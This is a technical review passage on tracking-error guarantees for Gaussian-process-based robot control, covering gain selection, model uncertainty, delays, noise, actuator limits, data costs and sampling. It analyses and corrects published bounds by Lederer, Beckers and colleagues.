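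The maximum must cover the whole path even if the engineer only cares about the error on one part of it. The set in Theorem 4.1 uses η(x) at the current state, so it shrinks as soon as the joint enters a well-sampled area, but the error takes time to shrink. In the running example, the joint can leave the unsampled left half of the circle with a large r. At k_c = 2, the excess takes 1.15 seconds to fall to a tenth of its initial value, and in that time the reference covers nearly a fifth of the circle. A time-varying bound can follow this decay.

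*Networked Online Learning for Control of Safety-Critical Resource-Constrained Systems* (Lederer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the certified set to choose which local GP models a robot should load in advance. The robot can store only part of its data and keeps the rest in the cloud. The set is a tube around the upcoming reference, as wide as the tracking error bound, and contains the states the robot may reach. The method draws random states from this tube to find which models the robot will need. If the tube were too narrow, the robot could reach a state whose model it had not loaded.

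### Room inside the region

If part of the certified set lies outside the region where the model error bound holds, the tracking error could reach that part and V could rise again. Lederer and colleagues therefore advise choosing k_c high enough that the state x_d + e lies in the interior of the region for every e in the certified set.

In the running example, the region allows velocity errors up to 2. The parallelogram of size R includes velocity errors up to 2R, so R can be at most 1, and η must stay below k_c = 2 throughout the set. With σ_f = l = 1, η is about 9.6 at the leftmost point of the circle, so the certificate fails at k_c = 2, although the joint might track well in practice. At k_c = 10, the certificate succeeds wherever the samples lie, because η cannot exceed about 9.7 anywhere.

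The region must also leave room for the starting error. In the 2021 synthetic test, the reference is again a circle of radius 2, and the region extends to ±4 in position and ±6 in speed. With k_c = 4 and λ = 2, the largest level set of V that stays inside the region around every point of the circle is V < 2.2. The joint may start up to 1.27 from the reference position if its speed matches the reference, or almost 4 from the reference speed if its position matches. The certified ellipse fits inside this level set if η is below about 5.5. Above that value, the theorem gives no guarantee for any starting state.

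Umlauft and Hirche allow any starting state by assuming that f is bounded everywhere. This gives a crude bound on the mismatch everywhere, which is enough to show that the error ends up in a bounded set. The GP bound has to hold only on that set. If the controller in the running example restricts μ(x) to the range of f, from 0 to 3, the mismatch can never exceed 3, so the position error ends up below 1.5 and the velocity error below 3 from any starting state. The GP region then has to include speeds up to 5 instead of 4, which hardly changes β.

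An engineer can also avoid searching the whole set by limiting how quickly the mismatch grows away from the reference. If f and μ have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_μ, the mismatch at the actual state is at most

η(x_d) + (L_f + L_μ)‖e‖

Lederer and colleagues use this inequality in their 2022 paper. Their 2023 paper on episodic learning uses a similar approach that needs η only along the reference, but it requires a minimum gain because the feedback has to grow faster with the error than the mismatch can.

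## How uncertainty weakens the gain

The formula η/k_c treats the model error and the gain as independent. But a tracking error can carry the joint to states where the model uncertainty is larger, and part of the feedback must then compensate for the extra mismatch. If the engineer also doesn't know exactly how strongly the motor acts, part of the feedback itself is wrong. Either effect lowers the effective gain in the bound, and enough uncertainty reduces it to zero.

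### Uncertainty that grows with the error

In their 2023 paper, Lederer and colleagues write the error equation as

ė = A_θe + b(f(x) − μ(x))

where θ is the list of feedback gains. For a joint, b = (0, 1), because the mismatch acts on the acceleration. Under the control law of the first section, A_θ has the rows (0, 1) and (−k_cλ, −(k_c + λ)), and its eigenvalues are −k_c and −λ.

The solution of this equation is

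e(t) = exp(A_θt) e(0) + ∫ exp(A_θ(t − t′)) b (f(x(t′)) − μ(x(t′))) dt′

with the integral running from 0 to t. The first term is the fading effect of the starting error. The integral adds up the effects of all past mismatches, each of which also fades. To limit how slowly they fade, Lederer and colleagues write A_θ = UΛU⁻¹, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. This gives

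‖exp(A_θt) b‖ ≤ ζ exp(λ_max(A_θ)t), with ζ = ‖U‖ ‖U⁻¹b‖

The other ingredient is a limit on the mismatch at the actual state. If σ changes by at most L_σ per unit of distance, then

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ≤ η(x_ref) + L_σ√β ‖e‖

where x_ref is the reference position and velocity together. Inserting both limits into the solution shows that ‖e(t)‖ never exceeds v(t), which solves

v̇ = (λ_max(A_θ) + L_σζ√β) v + ζη(x_ref)

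- v is the certified limit on the size of the error, with starting value v(0) = ‖U‖ ‖U⁻¹e(0)‖.
- λ_max(A_θ) is the largest real part of any eigenvalue. It is negative for a stable loop, and its size is the slowest decay rate, which for the joint is the smaller of k_c and λ.
- ζ measures how strongly a mismatch drives the error.
- L_σ is the steepest possible slope of σ. For the squared exponential kernel it is σ_f/l.
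- √β is the multiplier of σ in the model error bound η.

If the joint starts exactly on the reference, the error stays below the steady value

v̄ = ζ · max η(x_ref) / (|λ_max(A_θ)| − L_σζ√β)

The denominator is the effective gain. Uncertainty that grows with the error takes L_σζ√β away from the decay rate |λ_max|.

The main benefit is that the engineer only has to evaluate η along the reference and solve an equation for a single number v, instead of searching a whole set of states around the path. The bound also changes over time, so a sparse region raises it only while the reference is there and for a short time afterwards.

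With eigenvalues of −60 and −120, and with σ_f = l = 1 and √β = 9.6 as in the running example, ζ is 3.16 and the effective gain is 60 − 30.4 = 29.6 per second. The value of v settles at 1.03 where the path has no samples nearby (η ≈ 9.7) and at 0.11 where σ is 0.1 (η = 1.05). When the reference moves from the first region to the second, 90% of the difference between these values disappears within 0.08 seconds, while the reference covers about 1% of the circle. A bound based on the worst state would stay at 1.03 around the whole circle.

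As before, every state within v(t) of the reference must lie in the region where the model error bound holds. The theorem does not list this condition, although its proof relies on it.

The theorem also contains a misprint in the starting value, where it has ‖U‖ ‖Ue(0)‖ instead of ‖U‖ ‖U⁻¹e(0)‖. Suppose the joint in the last example starts 0.01 away from the reference position, at the right speed, and the model is perfect. Strong feedback then briefly drives the speed error to 0.3. This exceeds the limit of 0.014 given by the printed formula, while the correct formula gives 2.4. The running example has only two units of room around the path, so the correct formula cannot certify even this small starting error. The paper's learning procedure avoids the problem by starting each run on the reference.

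At high gain, the bound on ‖e‖ is also a loose bound on position error, because nearly all of it allows for velocity error. Dividing the largest possible mismatch by the stiffness gives a tighter one. At v = 0.11, the mismatch is at most 1.05 + 9.6 × 0.11 = 2.1 and the stiffness is k_cλ = 7,200, so the position error is at most 0.0003.

### The minimum gain

The bound exists only if

|λ_max(A_θ)| > L_σζ√β

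Otherwise v grows without limit. Suppose a joint has eigenvalues −s and −2s, so that λ = s and k_c = 2s in the control law. Once s is well above 1, ζ is close to √10 ≈ 3.16. With σ_f = l = 1 and √β = 9.6, s must therefore exceed 30.4 per second. The running example has s = 1, so its position-error gain would have to rise from 2 to more than 1,840, and its velocity-error gain from 3 to more than 91.

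Just above the minimum, the bound is extremely sensitive to the gain. For η = 1.05 along the whole path:

| s | Effective gain | Share of s that remains | Bound on ‖e‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.6 | 2% | 5.2 |
| 35 | 4.6 | 13% | 0.72 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 24% | 0.34 |
| 60 | 29.6 | 49% | 0.11 |
| 120 | 89.6 | 75% | 0.04 |

Increasing s from 31 to 60, slightly less than double, lowers the bound by a factor of 46. The first row is also useless in the running example, because an error of 5.2 would take the state out of the region. Increasing s from 60 to 120 lowers the bound by a factor of three, which is closer to the simple inverse relation of η/k_c.

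The choice of eigenvalues matters as much as their size, because ζ depends on the angle between the eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalues | ζ | s must exceed | Gain on position error | Gain on velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s and −1.1s | 21 | 202 | 44,800 | 424 |
| −s and −2s | 3.16 | 30 | 1,840 | 91 |
| −s and −10s | 1.58 | 15 | 2,300 | 167 |
| −s ± si (complex pair) | 1.41 | 14 | 370 | 27 |

Two nearly equal eigenvalues have nearly parallel eigenvectors, which makes U⁻¹ very large. The required gain then rises steeply, even though the joint's behaviour does not change sharply. A complex pair of eigenvalues, which lets the error overshoot slightly as it decays, needs the lowest gains in the table.

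Much of the requirement comes from the proof's use of ζ = 3.16. The proof holds for any ζ that satisfies ‖exp(A_θt) b‖ ≤ ζ exp(λ_max t), and for eigenvalues −s and −2s the smallest such ζ is √(1 + 1/s²), which is practically 1 here. Using this value lowers the minimum s from 30 to under 10 and the gain on the position error from 1,840 to 186. At s = 40, it lowers the bound from 0.34 to 0.035. An engineer can compute the smallest ζ numerically for any A_θ before the machine runs.

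The rest of the requirement comes from assuming that the mismatch grows without limit with distance, although in the running example it cannot exceed about 9.7. Capping the mismatch at this value in the equation for v gives a finite bound at any stable gain, at most ζ × 9.7/|λ_max|. But below the minimum gain, v rises to this maximum even if the path is densely sampled. Data on the path therefore improve the long-run bound only above the minimum gain.

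More data does not lower the minimum, because L_σ = σ_f/l depends only on the prior, and β rises slightly as samples accumulate. Data could help if the engineer replaced L_σ with the actual slope of σ near the path. If the samples lie only on a straight path, σ rises almost as steeply as the worst case allows. Spreading them over a band around the path keeps σ nearly flat and the extra mismatch small within the band.

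Raising k_c alone does not help either. With λ = 1, one eigenvalue stays at −1 for every k_c, so |λ_max| never rises above 1. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all eigenvalues move left as the gains grow. An engineer who has worked with η/k_c could easily overlook that assumption, because η/k_c does shrink when k_c alone rises.

Lederer and colleagues' minimum-gain condition, inequality (96), also has a sign error. They describe how the eigenvalues depend on the gains with an increasing function defined for non-negative numbers, then apply its inverse to −L_σζ√β, which is negative. The minus sign should be removed. Even the corrected inequality does not give the gain directly, because ζ also changes with the gains. The engineer has to choose gains, compute ζ and check whether the inequality holds.

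### When the effect of the input is unknown

So far the controller has known exactly what its input does. With a payload of unknown weight it does not, and the system becomes

ẋ₂ = f(x) + g(x)u

with g unknown as well. Lederer and colleagues treat this case in their 2020 paper. They assume that the sign of g is known and constant (positive, say), since otherwise the controller could not tell which way to push.

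A measurement of the acceleration gives only the sum f(x) + g(x)u. The GP can still separate the two functions if its kernel has the same structure:

k_f(x, x′) + u k_g(x, x′) u′

Two measurements taken with large inputs are then related through g, while two taken with inputs near zero are related only through f. Regression gives a prediction μ_f with error bound η_f for f, and a prediction μ_g with error bound η_g for g. Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 98% for δ = 0.01.

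The control law now divides by the predicted effect of the input:

u = (−k_c r − λe₂ + ẍ_d − μ_f(x)) / μ_g(x)

The prediction μ_g must not come near zero. Umlauft and Hirche showed earlier that a suitable prior ensures this. Putting the control law into the system equation gives

ṙ = −k_c r + (f(x) − μ_f(x)) + (g(x) − μ_g(x)) u

The last term is new, and its size depends on the input. Let α(x) = η_g(x)/μ_g(x) be the relative uncertainty about g. Then

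|(g(x) − μ_g(x)) u| ≤ α(x) ( |k_c r + λe₂| + |ẍ_d − μ_f(x)| )

The first part in the brackets is the feedback. An error in g scales it up or down, so it can reduce the gain. The second part is the input the joint needs to follow the curve and cancel friction and gravity, even with no tracking error. Here, an error in g acts like an extra load on the joint.

Lederer and colleagues bound the feedback part by (k_c + λ)|r| and arrive at

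|r| ≤ ( η_f(x) + α(x)|ẍ_d − μ_f(x)| ) / ( k_c(1 − α(x)/c) ), with c = k_c/(k_c + λ)

The denominator is the effective gain, which can also be written as k_c − α(k_c + λ). It is positive only if α < c. Since c is always below 1, α must also be below 1, which means that the whole error band of g lies above zero and the sign of g is certain. The condition α < c is slightly stricter than α < 1, by an amount that depends on the gains. For α = 0.8, for example, k_c must be more than four times λ. Raising k_c moves c towards 1 but never past it, so no gain can make the denominator positive when the sign of g is uncertain.

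With the running example's k_c = 2 and λ = 1, c is 2/3. If α = 0.3, the effective gain is 2 × (1 − 0.45) = 1.1, so 30% uncertainty about g reduces the gain by 45%. For a joint, a ±30% band corresponds to a payload that might raise the inertia by up to 86%. But because α includes the multiplier √β, a much smaller standard deviation can have the same effect. With √β = 9.6, a GP whose standard deviation for g is 3% of its prediction has an α of about 0.3, and at 7% the condition α < c fails.

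The proof has a gap in the feedback step. Since e₂ = r − λe₁,

|k_c r + λe₂| = |(k_c + λ)r − λ²e₁| ≤ (k_c + λ)|r| + λ²|e₁|

and the published version omits the last term. A simple repair uses the parallelogram from the previous section. If |r| is at most R, then |e₁| ends up at most R/λ, so the feedback part is at most (k_c + 2λ)R. The effective gain becomes k_c − α(k_c + 2λ), which is only 0.8 in the example.

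This repair is too pessimistic, because it assumes that r and e₁ take their worst values at the same moment. Following the response over time gives a better result. If the total mismatch never exceeds w, the feedback part k_c r + λe₂ ends up at most 1.25w for these gains, and at most 1.27w for any k_c and λ. The total mismatch is then at most the numerator above plus 1.25αw, which means an effective gain of k_c(1 − 1.25α). The results for α = 0.3 are:

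| Case | Effective gain | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint at rest with a constant mismatch | 1.40 | 30% |
| Bound from the response over time | 1.25 | 38% |
| Published formula | 1.10 | 45% |
| Simple repair | 0.80 | 60% |

The published formula is therefore safe at these gains, although its proof does not establish this. The true loss is between 30% and 38%. When k_c is much larger than λ, all of these figures are close to α. The omitted term hardly matters in the 2020 paper's simulation, where k_c = 40 and λ = 1.

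The extra load in the numerator can raise the limit on |r| as much as the lost gain does. On the circle of the running example, ẍ_d and f differ most near the rightmost point, by 2.6. If μ_f is close to f, 30% uncertainty about g adds 0.78 to the numerator. With η_f = 1.05, the limit on |r| rises from 0.53 to 1.83/1.25 = 1.46. The lost gain alone would raise it only to 0.84. A slower reference would reduce the part of the load due to ẍ_d, but a joint still needs an input to hold a heavy arm against gravity, and an error in g affects that input.

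### Several inputs

For a machine with several motors, g becomes a matrix, because the torque at one joint also accelerates the others. Lederer and colleagues state that their results extend directly to this case, but the number of functions to learn grows quickly. A two-joint arm has two entries in f and four in g. If each of the six error bounds fails with probability 1%, the union bound guarantees only a 94% probability that they all hold.

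Recent work on robot arms often avoids part of this problem by assuming that the inertia is known. Giacomuzzo and colleagues learn one independent GP for each joint and obtain a joint probability of (1 − δ)^N for N joints, again 94% for six joints at δ = 0.01. Their proof that the error goes to zero assumes that the arm stays in a bounded region. They plan to replace this assumption with one about the desired path alone, which would be much easier to check. *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees* trains separate GPs for rotation and translation and recomputes the ultimate bound after each round of learning. It gives the bound the lower of the two models' confidence levels, which is too optimistic because both models have to be right at once. If each model is right with 99% probability, the probability that both are right is only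 guaranteed to be at least 98%.

The same loss of gain appears in a different setting in Kallinikidis, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Learning of Feedback-Linearizing Representations*. They know the system's equations but use neural networks to find coordinates in which the system becomes linear. The networks are slightly wrong, which produces an additive error of at most d and an error of at most m in the effect of the inputs. For a fixed controller design, the squared radius of their certified set grows like

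(d² + m²V²) / (m₀² − m²)

where V is the largest input that the reference requires and m₀ is a limit set by the design. The error m adds to the numerator, shrinks the denominator and must stay below a limit, just as α does for a single input. At 90% of the limit, the smaller denominator alone makes the radius 2.3 times as large. The authors estimate d and m by taking the largest values at densely sampled states. Their numerical error sets are therefore not certified between the samples, and they name this as future work.

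### Unmeasured states and late predictions

All the bounds above also assume that the controller knows the state exactly. Many machines measure only an output, such as the angle, so they have to estimate the speed. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses an estimated state in its safety check when the true state is unavailable. Such a check needs an extra margin for the estimation error. If the estimator uses the learned model, model error enters twice, through the estimate and through the control law.

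*Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (Harry, Guay and colleagues, 2025) uses a GP to learn the input the machine needs in steady operation directly from input and output data, without a model-based estimator. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, the loop stays bounded and converges to a set that shrinks as the learned model becomes more accurate.

Computation delays weaken the guarantee even when the state is known exactly. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (Dai, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot may update its input every millisecond, while fast GP methods that learn during operation need about 40 to 200 milliseconds on a laptop. The controller waits for one computation to finish and then uses its result until the next one is ready, so a prediction can be up to two computation times old.

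In the running example, the reference state moves at 2 units per second and f changes by at most 1.03 per unit. If the joint follows the reference closely, a computation time of 40 milliseconds adds at most 0.16 to the mismatch. A computation time of 200 milliseconds adds at most 0.82, about four-fifths of the model error bound of 1.05 at a state where σ is 0.1.

Dai and colleagues include this in a time-varying bound much like the one for v. Its driving term has three parts: the model error at the time of the query, the change in f since then, and the change in the correct input since the last update. The third part grows with the steepness of the control law, and therefore with the gain. With the running example's gains, holding the input for one millisecond adds less than 0.01 per unit of mass to the driving term through the movement of the state. With eigenvalues of −60 and −120, the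 same formula gives at least 14, more than the largest possible model error. The formula overstates the real loss because it does not account for the reference moving along with the joint. Still, the high gains that the 2023 bound requires are hard to reconcile with this treatment of delays.

Adding a sample during operation takes computation time, so the next prediction is older by the time the controller uses it. Dai and colleagues therefore add a sample only if the error could otherwise exceed the desired bound before the next update takes effect. They prove that this rule gives the same tracking guarantee as adding a sample at every opportunity.

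Robots with the same unknown dynamics and a known mass matrix can also exchange predictions, as in *Asynchronous Cooperative Online Learning for Multi-Robot Control under Computational Delays* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each robot predicts only at its own state, so its neighbours receive a prediction that is late and made for a different state. The method accounts for the accuracy, the delay and the distance between the states when it combines the predictions. A neighbour's prediction is most useful when the robots move through similar states, because the distance between their states adds to the mismatch in the same way as a tracking error does.

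## What gain and data each buy, and what they cost

Apart from the small term γ, the certified tracking error is proportional to σ/k_c, so either doubling the gain k_c or halving the uncertainty σ halves it. Doubling the gain only requires changing a number in the controller. At the guaranteed rate for uniform samples, halving σ takes 64 times as much data for a single joint and 1,024 times as much for a two-joint arm.

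These data multiples are pessimistic. Lederer and colleagues (2021) simulated a joint with up to 10,000 samples on a uniform grid, and the certified error fell faster than the guaranteed rate. With a smooth kernel and dense samples, halving σ takes closer to four times the data. Even then, raising the gain looks much easier than collecting more data if only the certificate matters.

Data become more valuable as the required error shrinks. In their 2023 paper, Lederer and colleagues compare the learned controller with pure feedback, which has no model and must overcome all of f. Pure feedback needs a decay rate that grows like 1/error, whereas a controller with a model and suitable data needs one that grows only like √log(1/error).

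In the running example, the eigenvalues are −s and −2s, σ_f = l = 1, and |f| ≤ 3. Without a model, the bound on ‖e‖ is about 9.5/s. With a model, s must exceed about 30, and at twice that minimum the bound on ‖e‖ equals the value of σ on the path.

| Required bound on ‖e‖ | s without a model | s with a model | σ needed on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 61 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 950 | about 64 | 0.01 |
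| 0.001 | 9,500 | about 72 | 0.001 |

The last two values of s with a model are slightly higher because √β rises with the amount of data. For errors above about 0.3, pure feedback needs a lower certified gain than feedback with a model, because it has no minimum gain to exceed.

### What a high gain costs

The bound η/k_c always falls as k_c rises because its derivation ignores the harmful effects of high gain. It assumes exact state measurements, a continuous-time controller, a motor without limits, a rigid joint and nobody touching the machine. Raising the gain can therefore lower the bound while making the real machine behave worse. Beckers, Kulić and Hirche (2018), in *Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems*, give noise, actuator saturation and safety around people as reasons to keep the feedback gain low.

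**Sensor noise.** Suppose the measured r contains white noise of intensity S. For readings every T seconds with independent errors of variance s², S = s²T. The feedback multiplies this noise by k_c, and r then fluctuates with variance k_cS/2. A constant model error d adds an offset of d/k_c, so the mean square of r is

d²/k_c² + k_cS/2

This is smallest at k_c = (4d²/S)^(1/3).

For example, let a speed sensor give a reading every millisecond with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that S = 10⁻⁵. (The noise also enters through −λe₂ and μ(x), but at high gain these effects are small.) Where σ = 0.1, a typical model error is d = 0.1, while the certificate has to allow for η = 1.05:

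| k_c | Certified limit on \|r\| | Offset from model error | Fluctuation from noise | Actual r.m.s. value of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.066 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 76 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The best gain is about 16. Raising it to 200 cuts the certified limit to a twelfth but triples the actual error. The error is then six times the new limit. An engineer who used η instead of d in the formula would choose a gain of 76 and get nearly twice the smallest possible error.

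If the error in the measured r never exceeds ν, the limit η/k_c + ν is valid again. But this limit also falls as k_c rises, so we can't use it to find the best gain either. Dai and colleagues include computing delays but leave noise in the measured state to future work.

**Digital control.** A computer reads the sensors every T seconds and holds the motor input constant in between. With a perfect model, each period multiplies r by 1 − k_cT. The error decays to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires k_cT < 2. If the input arrives one period late, the requirement tightens to k_cT < 1.

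For the whole joint, including the term −λe₂, the condition without a delay is (k_c + λ)T < 2. At T = 1 millisecond, k_c + λ must stay below 2,000 per second. At 40 milliseconds, the time Dai and colleagues quote for a fast online GP, it must stay below 50 per second. With eigenvalues −s and −2s, the 40-millisecond limit keeps s below 17, but the certificate in the table above requires s above 30. An engineer should therefore run the feedback on a fast local computer and let only the GP prediction arrive late.

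**Actuator limits.** If the control law's output exceeds what the motor can deliver, the motor applies its maximum, and the equation for ṙ no longer describes the joint. In the running example, following the circle requires an input of up to 2.6. If the motor can supply 5, about 2.4 is left for feedback at that peak. With the original gains, the position error can grow to 1.2 before the motor saturates. With eigenvalues of −60 and −120, the stiffness k_cλ is 7,200, and the motor saturates at an error of about 0.0003.

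Small errors need little feedback, even at high gains. Once the error is inside the certified set, the feedback never exceeds η(1 + 2λ/k_c), which falls slightly as k_c rises. The problems come from starting errors and noise. A joint that starts 0.1 from its reference needs a feedback input of 720 at the higher gains, and noise from the speed sensor above makes the requested input jump by about 18 from one millisecond to the next. Before relying on the certificate, an engineer has to check that the motor can supply the requested input at every state the proof covers, including the starting states.

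**Flexible parts.** Gearboxes and long links bend, so the torque reaches the joint late and makes it vibrate. In a simple model with resonance frequency ω and damping ratio ξ, the loop for r is stable only if k_c < 2ξω. For a resonance at 10 hertz with a damping ratio of 0.05, the limit is 6.3 per second. The running example's gain of 2 is below this limit, but any of the high gains discussed earlier would make such a joint oscillate with growing amplitude.

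If a person blocks the joint at a distance e₁ from its reference, the joint pushes with a torque of Jk_cλe₁, where J is the moment of inertia and k_cλ is the stiffness. With J = 0.5 kg m² and an error of 0.1 radians, which is 5 centimetres at the end of a half-metre arm, the end of the arm pushes with 0.2 newtons at a stiffness of 2. At a stiffness of 7,200, it would push with 720 newtons if the motor were strong enough. The force can keep growing because the reference keeps moving while the joint is blocked. The certificate doesn't apply during contact, because the person's force is not part of the function f that the GP learned.

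### Gains that vary with uncertainty

A constant gain has to be high enough for the least certain part of the path, and the machine pays for it everywhere. *Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Lagrangian Systems* (2018) proposes adapting the gain to the accuracy of the model in order to keep it as low as possible. Beckers, Kulić and Hirche extend this idea and calculate the size of the resulting error. Their control law for a robot arm is

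u = Ĥ(q)q̈_d + Ĉ(q, q̇)q̇_d + ĝ(q) + μ − K_d(Σ_d)ė − K_p(Σ_p)e

Here q is the list of joint angles, q_d the desired angles and e = q − q_d. Ĥ, Ĉ and ĝ are the engineer's estimates of the inertia, the velocity-dependent forces and gravity, and μ is the GP's prediction of the torque that these estimates miss. The velocity gain K_d depends on the GP variance Σ_d at the current angles and speeds. The position gain K_p depends on a variance Σ_p that the GP computes from the angles alone. In one example, both gains are 10 plus 100 times the variance.

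The stability condition is that both gains vary continuously and stay between fixed positive limits. The tracking error then enters a ball of calculable radius with the stated probability. The Lyapunov function includes the energy stored in the position feedback, which acts like a spring whose stiffness changes with the angle. K_p must not depend on speed, because a spring whose stiffness also changed with speed would have no definite stored energy.

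The proof has a gap when the reference moves. The published derivative of the Lyapunov function omits the energy added to the spring when the reference moves to angles where the spring is stiffer. For one joint, the missing term can reach |q̇_d|K′e²/2, where K′ is the steepest slope of the gain. Limiting the gains is therefore not sufficient, and the joint also needs either enough damping or a gain that changes slowly. For a joint with unit inertia and a perfect model, a constant velocity gain above √k_max − √k_min is enough, however fast the position gain varies between k_min and k_max. For a position gain between 10 and 110, this threshold is 7.3.

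The published radius also gives no credit for varying the gain. It combines the largest model error anywhere with the lowest gain anywhere, and it grows when the upper limit on K_p rises. The filtered error gives a better certificate. The function V = r²/2 does not contain k_c, so the gain may vary with the state without adding any term to V̇. An engineer can choose a limit R for |r| and set

k_c(x) = max( k_min, η(x)/R )

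with k_min > 0 and λ constant. V then falls whenever |r| > R, at every state where the model error bound holds. This also avoids the circular search for the largest η, because the gain adjusts to η at the actual state. In the running example with R = 0.5, the gain is 2.1 where σ = 0.1 and about 19 where there are no data. A constant gain would have to be 19 around the whole circle.

Beckers and colleagues tested their law on a simulated two-joint arm with 576 training samples:

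| Controller | Position gain | Velocity gain | Largest position error | Largest velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model only | 10 | 10 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| With GP, constant gains | 7.0 | 6.1 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| With GP, variable gains | 7.0 to 9.4 | 6.1 to 9.4 | 0.082 | 0.100 |

The GP more than halved the position error at lower gains, and variable gains reduced it by another 23%. But the constant gains equaled the minimum of the variable ones, so the 23% improvement may come from higher gain alone. A fair test would also include constant gains of 9.4.

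The main objection to such laws is that they make the machine stiffest where least is known about it. Where σ(x) is high, the machine has rarely or never been, so it is more likely to meet an unexpected obstacle or a person, and a stiff joint pushes harder against either. Noise and flexibility also limit the gain, and a poor model doesn't raise those limits. Near people, it is safer to keep the reference out of regions with high σ(x) until there are data, or to accept a larger certified error there.

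Variable gains also require an accurate σ(x). If the fitted length scale is too long, the controller sets its gain too low far from the data, where the model error is largest. A constant gain doesn't compound the effect of a badly fitted prior in this way, because it doesn't depend on σ(x).

### What dense data cost

Collecting more data takes machine time. If the first data set took an hour of motion, 64 times as much takes nearly three days of continuous running, and 1,024 times as much takes six weeks. Sampling faster can only partly replace longer runs, because readings taken in quick succession come from nearly the same state and often have correlated noise. A gearbox also wears over six weeks, so its friction may change while the data are being collected.

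The most useful samples are often the most dangerous to collect. They lie in regions where σ is high, so the machine has to operate where its model is least reliable. The first runs therefore need either a high gain or a lot of free space, and the engineer can lower the gain only after collecting the data.

A machine that repeats one path needs fewer samples, but the number still rises quickly as the required error shrinks. For their episodic method, which collects new data on each run, Lederer and colleagues derive a sampling interval that is always short enough to achieve the required error. The interval is proportional to the cube of that error, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. With σ_f = l = 1 and σ_n² = 0.01, an error of 0.01 on the running example's circle requires a sample about every 0.8 milliseconds, or 7,900 per lap.

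More samples also slow down the computer. Exact GP regression has to factorise the N-by-N matrix K + σ_n²I, which takes about N³/3 operations and N² numbers of memory. Starting from the running example's 81 samples, the guaranteed multiples lead to:

| Samples | Operations to factorise | Time at 10 billion operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 180,000 | under 0.1 milliseconds | 0.05 MB |
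| 5,184 (64 times) | 46 billion | 5 seconds | 215 MB |
| 82,944 (1,024 times) | 190 trillion | 5 hours | 55 GB |

The factorisation can be done before the machine runs. During operation, computing μ(x) takes only about N operations, but σ(x) takes about N². With 5,184 samples, computing σ(x) takes nearly 3 milliseconds, too slow for a control loop that runs every millisecond. A constant-gain controller needs only μ(x), but a controller with variable gains also needs σ(x).

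### Fast approximations that keep a bound

Many approximations make GPs faster, but they are of little use for a certificate if the model error bound no longer holds. The most common kind, the sparse GP, summarises N samples by M artificial ones and reduces the training computation to order NM². *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* notes that such methods typically lack guarantees on the prediction error.

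The simplest way to preserve the bound is to keep fewer samples. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) keeps exactly p samples, removing old ones as new ones arrive. Updating the previous result takes on the order of p² operations instead of p³. The model is still an exact GP, so the usual bound applies, provided that the choice of samples doesn't depend on their measured values. However, σ is larger wherever the method has removed data. The paper therefore balances accuracy near the current state against accuracy where the machine may go later.

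Another approach splits the data among many small GPs. In their 2022 paper on networked learning, Lederer and colleagues arrange these GPs in a tree that grows as data arrive. The computation per update grows only with log N, and the method can run up to 1,000 updates per second. The streaming method limits the number of local models and the number of samples in each. When a model is full, one version starts a new model and the other replaces the sample farthest from the model's centre.

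Lederer and colleagues say that their local models keep a uniform error bound, but Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, write that they know of no earlier fast method with such a bound and that splitting the data makes one difficult to derive. Lederer and colleagues are right for weighted averages, because if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the error of the average is at most the same average of the local bounds. The local bounds must all hold at once, but for 100 models this raises √β only from 9.6 to 10.0. The bound loosens more near the border between two models, where each has only part of the nearby data and σ is therefore larger.

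Jagdt and colleagues instead approximate the kernel by a sum of M sine and cosine terms with frequencies on a fixed grid, which turns GP regression into ordinary linear regression with M coefficients. Training then takes on the order of M³ operations, and adding a sample takes on the order of M², however many samples there are. Their bound is the usual multiplier times σ(x), plus two terms for the part of the function that the missing frequencies would have described. Both terms shrink as M grows, and for the squared exponential kernel an engineer can calculate a limit on them.

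In simulation, the method let an inverted pendulum explore its surroundings under safety constraints about as well as an exact GP did. Its computing time hardly changed with the size of the data set, so it was faster than the exact GP once there were enough data. The guarantee still requires the norm limit B. The test used an estimate of B made from noise-free samples of the model error, and an engineer with a real machine does not have such samples.

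The number of terms also rises steeply with the number of state variables. With σ_f = l = 1, a norm of 5 and a truncation error of 0.01, a rough count gives at least 250 terms for the running example's region and at least 11,000 for the region of the two-joint arm. The method reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of thousands for a single joint with 5,184 samples, but for the arm it saves no computation until the data set exceeds about 11,000 samples.

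## Choosing where to sample next

Collecting data takes machine time and computation, so an engineer should sample where new data would lower the certified error most. The engineer can find these states with the Lyapunov condition η(x) < k_c|r|, which must hold at a state x for the proof to guarantee that V = r²/2 decreases there. The engineer can check it without visiting x, because σ(x) doesn't depend on the measured values. If the condition fails at x for errors larger than the target, the controller needs more samples there or a higher gain.

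### Information about f and information for the task

The usual measure of a sample's value is how much information it gives about f as a whole. For a sample at x, this is ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/σ_n²), so the most informative sample is always where σ(x) is largest.

In the running example with σ_f = l = 1, the measure gives a value of 2.3 to a sample in the corner of the region, at (−6, −4). It gives slightly less to one at the leftmost point of the circle, and at most 0.25 to one at the rightmost point. It is correct in rating the right half of the circle as well sampled. But an engineer who followed the measure would sample the corner before the circle, even though the joint does not need to go near the corner.

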